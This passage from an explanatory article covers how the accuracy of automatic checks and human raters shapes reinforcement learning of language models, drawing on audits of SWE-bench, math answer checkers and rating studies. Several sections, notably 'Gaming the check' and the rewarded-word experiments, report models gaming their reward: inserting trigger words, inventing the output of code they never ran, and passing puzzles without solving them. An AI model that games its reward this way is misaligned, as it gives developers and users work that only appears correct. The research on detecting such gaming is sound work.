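where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. With J above 0, p shrinks and the model improves. At 0 there is no systematic push, and p only drifts with the luck of sampling. Below 0, p grows and training makes the model worse. The factor p²(1 - p)² makes learning slow when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because the outputs in a group then rarely differ.

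For a request that the model gets right half the time, J/σ is 2 with a perfect check, 1.70 with the test suite above and 0.84 with the rater. So the model would learn 85% as fast from the test suite as from a perfect check, and 42% as fast from the rater.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the results of the problems' tests as the truth and flipped some of them at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, the results were:

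| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| -0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The directions match the equation. The theory also predicts that a model trained with any positive J eventually gets as good as one trained with a perfect check, but takes longer. The experiment couldn't confirm this because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind. It also left out the KL penalty. According to the same analysis, the accuracy of a model trained with that penalty settles at a level that depends on J, so a worse check permanently lowers accuracy.

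The two runs with a J of 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false passes are more dangerous than false fails. Their equation supports this only for a model that is usually wrong. When 12.8% of programs are correct, J/σ is about 1.56 for the check that makes only false fails and 0.68 for the check that makes only false passes, because the many false passes increase σ, the spread of the rewards. When 87.2% of programs are correct, the two values are reversed.

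Other experiments only partly agree with the theory. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions (J = 0.2), only slightly below the 75.9% it scored with accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was higher (0.4). A positive J evidently doesn't guarantee that a particular model will learn.

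### Errors that a model can learn to produce

Real checks violate the J result's assumption that their error rates depend only on whether an output is right or wrong. For example, a test suite with no empty-list case will pass every program that fails only on empty lists. If the model starts to write more such programs, the suite passes a larger share of the model's wrong outputs and J falls.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied faults in automatic checkers using sums such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756. They began with an accurate checker and added one fault at a time. In one version, the checker also passed any answer that contained a particular word.

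Suppose that 1% of wrong answers contain the word at the start of training. J is then 0.99, which looks excellent. But those answers earn a full reward, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, every answer passes and J falls to 0.

The effect on accuracy depended on which word was rewarded. Models rewarded for "Certainly" mostly put it before otherwise sensible working, and their accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for models trained with an accurate checker. Models rewarded for "python" began writing code they couldn't run and making up its output, and their accuracy fell to 0.6%. Random errors and false fails mostly just slowed training, since a model can learn to avoid a format that the checker rejects.

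Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting answers that were close to the right one. The share of wrong answers that passed rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, and the model stopped improving. Ma and colleagues' chart check has a similar tolerance, so a model could exploit it in the same way. An asymmetrical tolerance let fewer wrong answers through than a symmetrical one, but it could make accuracy collapse, while the symmetrical one only stopped accuracy from rising.

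So a low error rate before training is not very reassuring. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their review that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the check makes it. The review covers 58 studies, but its evidence is fairly narrow because 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

For the same reason, J probably makes the rater in the earlier example look better than she is, because the 60% of wrong outputs she accepts are the ones that look right rather than a random sample.

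### Wrong programs that pass

Test suites with too few tests are the best-documented source of false passes. The HumanEval coding benchmark originally had only a few tests per task. In 2023, EvalPlus expanded them 80-fold with generated inputs, and models' measured success rates fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model was allowed. EvalPlus also found that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

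More extensive tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MBPP in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that the extended tests rejected. When the researchers inspected such programs, only about half were actually wrong.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines how these false passes affect training. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance and trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on the same MBPP tasks with either the original or the extended tests as the reward. The original tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but on new tasks the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than about 0.75 points.

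That effect is surprisingly small, given that Wen and colleagues' model got much better at passing weak tests with wrong programs. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task, so a trick that works on one task probably fails on the next. Wen and colleagues' tests were easy for every problem, so handling only easy inputs helped on all of them. The MBPP runs also lasted only 400 steps, and a larger model might find more gaps to exploit.

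Tests for real software projects have larger gaps. The SWE-bench benchmark uses problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the project's code and has to write a code change, or patch, that fixes the problem. The patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, mostly taken from the developers' own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers select 500 of the better tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified.

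*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to change `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, also had to change to keep working. A patch without the second change passed every test because the tests checked only the output of `escape()`.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares audits of such tests. One audit, PatchDiff, covered 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the developers' tests, not just the selected ones, showed that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong. The auditors then ran each patch and the developers' fix on newly generated inputs. The two behaved differently in 260 cases, and the developers' tests had missed 215 of these.

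Not all 260 are false passes. The auditors examined 77 of them by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the problem report didn't specify the correct behavior for the relevant input.

Another project, *SWE-ABS* (2026), added tests for code that the existing tests never ran, then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. Wu and colleagues report that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. However, an inspection before the main run found that new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks accepted only patches that shared some peculiarity of the developers' fix. The project revised or removed those tests, but any it missed would make the 20% too high by rejecting correct patches.

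Sometimes the tests are fine but the program that reads their results has errors. The UTBoost audit corrected only that program, which changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

### Correct programs that fail

OpenAI's audit found mostly the opposite problem, tests that can reject correct code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company picked 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and in another 18.8% they checked for extra features that it didn't ask for.

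One task asked for a tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Another task described one of three problems that the developers had fixed together, but its tests covered all three.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, so the audit was likely to find false fails but unlikely to find false passes. The 59.4% figure also doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, but it does mean that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, about 16%, were faulty. The best models were scoring 80.9% by then, so faulty tasks could account for most of their remaining failures.

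OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The project's later history was apparently in the model's training data. Such a fix may well be correct, but it is poor evidence that the model can solve new problems.

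OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, and a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200. Low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the main fault in 9.4% of tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the rest.

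The best models' pass rate on those tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes are probably false, but models can also guess what an unclear task requires.

*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often test scripts are too strict compared with too lenient. The researchers built an AI judge that reads and runs submitted code, then had people settle 371 cases in which it disagreed with an ordinary test script. People sided with the judge in 98.6% of them. Of the script's errors, 36.0% came from being too strict, 27.0% from being too lenient, and 32.8% from breakdowns such as failing to process the output. Only 93 of the cases involved fixing code; the others involved setting up software or writing tests. Because people reviewed only disagreements,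 they would have missed any errors that the judge and the script both made, so these figures don't show how often either is wrong overall.

### Correct answers that fail

A program that checks mathematics has to recognise that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, even though mathematics seems easier to check because the program only has to compare a final answer with a stored one.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used answer checkers by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was a false fail. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the errors, and adding a full stop after the answer could be enough to get it rejected. Two settings of the same software disagreed on half of the answers. Models don't produce all these variants equally often,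 so the percentages are not error rates for real outputs.

One of the four checkers never rejected a correct answer unless it crashed, but it did accept wrong ones. It allowed an error of 0.01%, which is 1 in 10,000, so it passed every answer that was off by one when the stored answer was 10,000 or more. It caught every such error when the stored answer was smaller. A model that miscounted large collections by one would get full marks from this checker every time, despite the small factual error.

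On real model outputs, rule-based checkers seldom pass a wrong answer but often reject correct ones. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review compared such a checker with a language model acting as the checker, on 500 competition problems:

| Checker | Correct answers failed | Wrong answers passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |

Learned checkers can also be too strict. A reward model for mathematics, tested on other data, failed 39.2% of correct answers and passed only 2.0% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.59. Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics, recognising only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

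False fails make up a larger share of rejections as a model improves. Suppose a checker rejects 10.4% of correct answers and every wrong one. If the model is right half the time, about 9% of rejections are mistakes. If it is right 90% of the time, about 48% are. *TinyV* (2025) describes an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% had been wrongly rejected, often because the model's answer or the stored answer included ordinary words. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers produce more false fails when the model in training is stronger.

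*TinyV* trained a small language model to recheck only rejected answers. Using it during training raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step about 6% slower. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers the small model accepted. This matters because *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that language-model checkers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but easier for a model in training to exploit.

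### Gaming the check

A model games a check when it scores well without doing the task the check was meant to measure. This can happen without any intention to cheat. If a shortcut earns a reward in a few attempts, training makes it more likely, just as it does with a good solution.

How often models exploit automatic checks varies widely by model and task. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which scripts graded 13 leading models on tasks that required using software tools. Depending on the model, between 0% and 22.3% of attempts exploited the grader. On a set of logic puzzles, one model trained with verifiable rewards passed the check on up to 74% of the hard ones without finding the rule that the puzzle asked for.

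Better checks can prevent much of this. In the work on software tools, repairing the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. Developers also have to check the examples a model learns to imitate before reinforcement learning starts. In another experiment, only 1.2% of the worked examples contained gaming, yet two of the six models trained on them were gaming the check within 100 steps. The other four did so rarely or never.

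The training reward rises whether the model is solving the tasks or exploiting the check, so it can't be used on its own to detect gaming. The usual solution is to score a sample of outputs with a second, stricter check that isn't used in training. In the puzzle experiment, the training reward and the stricter check's score began to diverge after about 250 steps.

### CharTide's test

A model that writes charting code can easily earn more reward without drawing better charts, because a program that draws a poor chart earns some reward while one that crashes earns none. He et al. ran into this problem when they rewarded a model mainly for code that ran.

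Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *CharTide*, tested for this in their own training. Their model takes a picture of a chart and writes code to reproduce it. A vision-language model then answers up to ten questions about the new chart, such as its title or the size of a value, and the share of correct answers is the main part of the reward. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only charts for which the vision-language model could answer at least nine in ten from the original picture. A second part of the reward uses image embeddings to measure how similar the two pictures are.

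The test divides the average reward by the share of programs that run. Suppose 80% of programs run at first and their charts earn 0.70 on average. Programs that fail earn 0, so the overall average is 0.56. Later 95% run and their charts still earn 0.70, which raises the overall average to 0.665. Dividing 0.665 by 0.95 gives 0.70, which shows that the charts are no better.

In CharTide's training, both parts of the reward kept rising after this division, so the model was learning more than how to write code that runs. If anything, the test slightly understates the model's improvement, because programs that used to crash were probably attempts at difficult charts, which would lower the average once they ran.

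The paper's claim that the result "strongly refutes" gaming is too strong. The divided score still comes from the same questions and embeddings, so it would also rise if the model had learned to exploit either. The ten questions may not cover the one bar drawn at 48, and the answers allow some numerical error. Embeddings can miss wrong labels and shifted data points, as UniCoder reports.

Scores that were not part of the reward are better evidence of real improvement. On Plot2Code, a measure of how well the text matches the original chart rose from 58.2 to 59.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 58.1 to 64.6 for the 8-billion one. The whole gain is therefore unlikely to have come from gaming the reward, but the text can match even when an unlabelled bar has the wrong height. To check bar heights, the researchers would need to use charts with known data and compare the drawn values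 with that data at several points during training.

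## When to use human raters, automatic checks or both

Raters miss small errors, and automatic checks pass some wrong outputs and fail some correct ones. Developers can measure J for both on a sample of outputs whose errors are known, then use whichever scores higher. For many tasks, though, the choice is fairly clear in advance.

### When preference labels are a poor fit

RLHF suits a task badly when these conditions hold:

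- Correctness depends on details that a rater can't see without looking something up or working something out.
- Wrong outputs look as good as right ones, so appearance is no guide.
- Errors are rare.
- An automatic check costs less than a careful review.

The first two conditions do the most harm together, since raters who miss an error go by appearance.

When errors are rare, preference labels are inefficient as well as unreliable. Suppose 1% of a model's charts have a wrong bar, and a developer sorts 2,000 charts into 1,000 random pairs. Only about 20 pairs will contain one right and one wrong chart. If raters notice 20% of errors and otherwise choose at random, about 12 of those labels will favour the right chart and 8 the wrong one. The other 980 labels carry almost no information about the error. A script that compares every bar with the data table would find all the faulty charts in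 seconds.

Whether a check is worth writing depends on how often developers can reuse it. The three CodePrefBench developers spent a combined 23.4 minutes on each pair, so an hour of writing tests takes as much work as labelling two or three pairs. That hour is worthwhile in reinforcement learning, where a model may write hundreds of programs for the same task, but less so if the tests will only run on two programs.

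Here is how the conditions apply to five tasks:

| Task | Can a rater see the errors? | Possible check | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart from a known data table | Rarely, if a value is slightly off | Compare the drawn values with the table | Check the values, then let raters judge the design |
| Sorting function | Only by tracing it or running it on the right input | Compare its results with those of a trusted sorting function | Use the check alone, unless readability matters |
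| Query for an ambiguous question | Not until someone decides what the question means | Compare the rows with those of a reference query | Have a person settle the meaning, then use the check |
| Web page design | Mostly, since layout and style are visible | Test that the page loads and its links work | Remove broken pages, then use raters |
| Research proposal | Some of them, with expertise and time | None for overall merit | Use experts, and record how often they disagree |

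The sorting function is the easiest case. Python already has a reliable one, so a developer can generate thousands of random lists and compare the two functions' results without storing any answers. Some of the lists should contain repeated numbers, or the check will pass a function that drops duplicates.

When a user's question is ambiguous, testing can't show which meaning the user intended. For example, a user might ask for a doctor's diagnosis when two tables have a diagnosis column. The developer can rewrite the question, accept both readings, or reward the model for asking the user to clarify.

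### What people judge that tests don't

Programs that pass the same tests can still differ in ways that matter to the people who maintain them. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 people with software engineering backgrounds rate 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one respect: the number of comments, how far the code is split into functions, readability, or how quickly running time and memory use grow with the input.

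Three people rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. On average, two people's ratings of the same pair were 1.74 points apart. Raters disagreed least about readability (1.49 points) and most about comments (1.93). Two people picking numbers from this scale at random would differ by 1.94 points on average.

The raters saw a note explaining how the programs differed, so they probably disagreed because their taste and experience differed, not because they had missed something. Tests can't settle such disagreements. An ordinary reward model can't either, because it gives a program the same score for every user. If a user wants few comments, the practical solution is to let the user say so.

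Language models were not a good substitute for the raters. GPT-5 used the scale much as people did overall, but its rating of a pair was on average 1.85 points from the mean human rating, which is further apart than two people's ratings were. When Mokhova and colleagues read its explanations for 20 pairs that differed in efficiency, they found it sometimes chose the slower program because that program looked simpler.

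One of the study's examples, a pair of functions that return Fibonacci numbers, is a good argument for running tests before asking about style. One function has few comments and the other has many. The one with few comments prints "Incorrect input" for negative numbers. But given 0, which is also invalid because the function counts from 1, it tries to add the results for -1 and -2 and crashes. A rater comparing comments has no reason to notice this, but a test with 0 as the input would catch it.

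Tests also omit much of what a software project requires. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written patches for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They were not told who had written each patch.

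The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions were fairly noisy. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores.

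Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In others, the maintainers thought the patch didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they also found faults that the tests had missed. Valid patches rarely failed the tests. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one of them.

The models were at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so current models may do better. But training a model only to pass tests does not reward it for following a project's conventions unless the tests cover them.

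### When no check exists

Nobody can write a program that reliably scores a research proposal, because the proposal's value depends on work not yet done. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well people and models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

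Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time. Afterward, agreement rose to 68% among preferences held with strong confidence, but fell to 49% across all preferences. Discussion seems to have helped mainly by making a researcher's confidence a better predictor of whether others would agree.

Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's agreement rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

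The instructions asked judges not to focus on how well each proposal answered its research question, but the models focused on it anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too little time, about ten minutes per proposal including discussion, and that the models couldn't search the web. The objection seems fair, and more time might raise both scores. But the scores would still measure agreement with one researcher's opinion, and even a proposal that most experts prefer could fail.

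### Check first, then ask people

For charts, code and web pages, developers can run an automatic check on every output and have raters compare only those that pass. A rater who then prefers one chart for its colours does no harm, because both charts correctly show the bar at 50.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 60 of them correct, and a test suite passes 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. Then 57 correct programs and 4 wrong ones pass. If developers pair programs at random, about 48% of pairs contain one correct and one wrong program before testing, but only about 12% do among the programs that pass. Raters will probably miss many of the errors that the tests missed. It therefore makes sense to ask raters about readability or design, and to improve the tests if the remaining errors matter.

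Developers should keep the same order when they calculate a reward. Suppose a program gets 1 point for passing the tests and up to 2 points from a reward model for style. An elegant but wrong program with 1.8 points for style then scores higher than a plain, correct one with 0.3 for style and 1.3 in total. Giving all failed programs the lowest possible reward prevents this.

When an automatic check filters outputs before rating, raters never see the correct outputs it rejects. For example, if a chart check requires bars to be in the same order as the table, it will reject correct charts that sort them by height, and the raters' labels can't correct that. People should look at a random sample of the rejected outputs, preferably before training starts.

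### Letting raters run the program

Raters can judge a program's behaviour more easily if they can watch it run. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a website where people ask for a program, try versions by two unnamed models side by side, and vote for the better one. They can click buttons, type into forms and edit the code. The site recorded more than 14,000 sessions in five months. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations in which the code ran and the user had made at least two requests.

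They then asked 15 models to predict the votes, first from the code alone and then from the code and the results of running it, such as error messages and screenshots. The models could choose either program or a tie. The table shows how often four of the models matched the human vote.

| Model judge | Code alone | Code and results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
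| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

The results helped 13 of the 15 models, by 1.7 to 9.2 points. The other two, both from the InternVL3 family, did worse. The benefit was especially large for programs that draw diagrams, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 56.4% to 76.5%. This makes sense, because it is hard to picture a diagram from its code.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that people also need to run code to judge it reliably, and cite earlier studies in support. Their own experiment varied only what the models saw, so it doesn't measure how much running the programs improved people's votes. A model that matched more votes wasn't necessarily better at finding errors, since people may have voted for the nicer design.

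Of 5,557 recorded interactions with web pages, games and other visual programs, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice a broken button or an ugly layout. But if a shopping page leaves the last price out of the total, users will notice only if they add up the prices themselves. Kabir and colleagues' participants could also run code, and they still missed many wrong answers.

### Giving a model judge tools

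A language model can also run tests on a program before choosing between two answers. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that first selects which tools would help. It can search the web to check facts, or run code to check programs and calculations. The tool that checks programs can write its own tests. The judge then uses the findings to pick the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary model judge picks instead.

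For the hardest test, the researchers paired a correct solution with a failed GPT-4 program for each of 310 competition problems from APPS. They also tested the judge on long factual answers, after inserting errors into some of them.

| Answers judged | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition programs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programs | GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |
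| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short instructions | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |

Without tools, the judges did worse than random guessing on the programs. They usually preferred GPT-4's faulty code, possibly because models tend to favour writing that resembles their own. Training on their labels would have rewarded wrong programs. With tools, they usually preferred the correct code, but they still chose wrongly in almost three pairs out of ten. Running APPS's own tests would have been more accurate, so a judge with tools is most useful for tasks that have no tests.

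Tools didn't always help. On simple programs, where GPT-4 models already chose correctly more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. On difficult school mathematics problems, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with detailed instructions did better without tools. These models are now old, and newer ones should be better at writing tests and interpreting the results.

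Three people without special expertise also judged the factual answers. They called 18% of pairs a tie and were right about 77% of the rest, slightly below the best judges with tools. Findeis and colleagues still recommend using model judges alongside people rather than in place of them, because a model trained on a judge's labels can learn to produce whatever that judge rates highly. A critic model that points out possible errors to a rater, like the one OpenAI tested, also keeps people involved.

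### Who writes the tests

Automatic checks also depend on human judgement. Someone decides which inputs to test, what the program should return for them, and which differences from the reference answer matter. If a language model writes the tests, someone still has to check whether they match what the user asked for.

Developers often save work by reusing tests written for another purpose, and OpenAI gives this as one reason for the faults in its coding benchmarks. Open-source programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, usually after discussing it with colleagues, and have no reason to make those tests accept every other correct solution. To make the tests a fair check, someone has to remove requirements that came up only in that discussion or add them to the task description.

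The best argument for human labels is that raters can recognise problems they didn't anticipate, whereas someone writing an automatic check has to think of them in advance. MM-ReCoder's rules gave full marks to a chart with overlapping labels, but a rater would probably have seen the overlap at a glance.

Raters can help developers improve automatic checks. If raters keep rejecting charts that passed the checks, and give overlapping labels as the reason, a developer can add a rule that compares the positions of the labels. This only works if the rating form asks for reasons.
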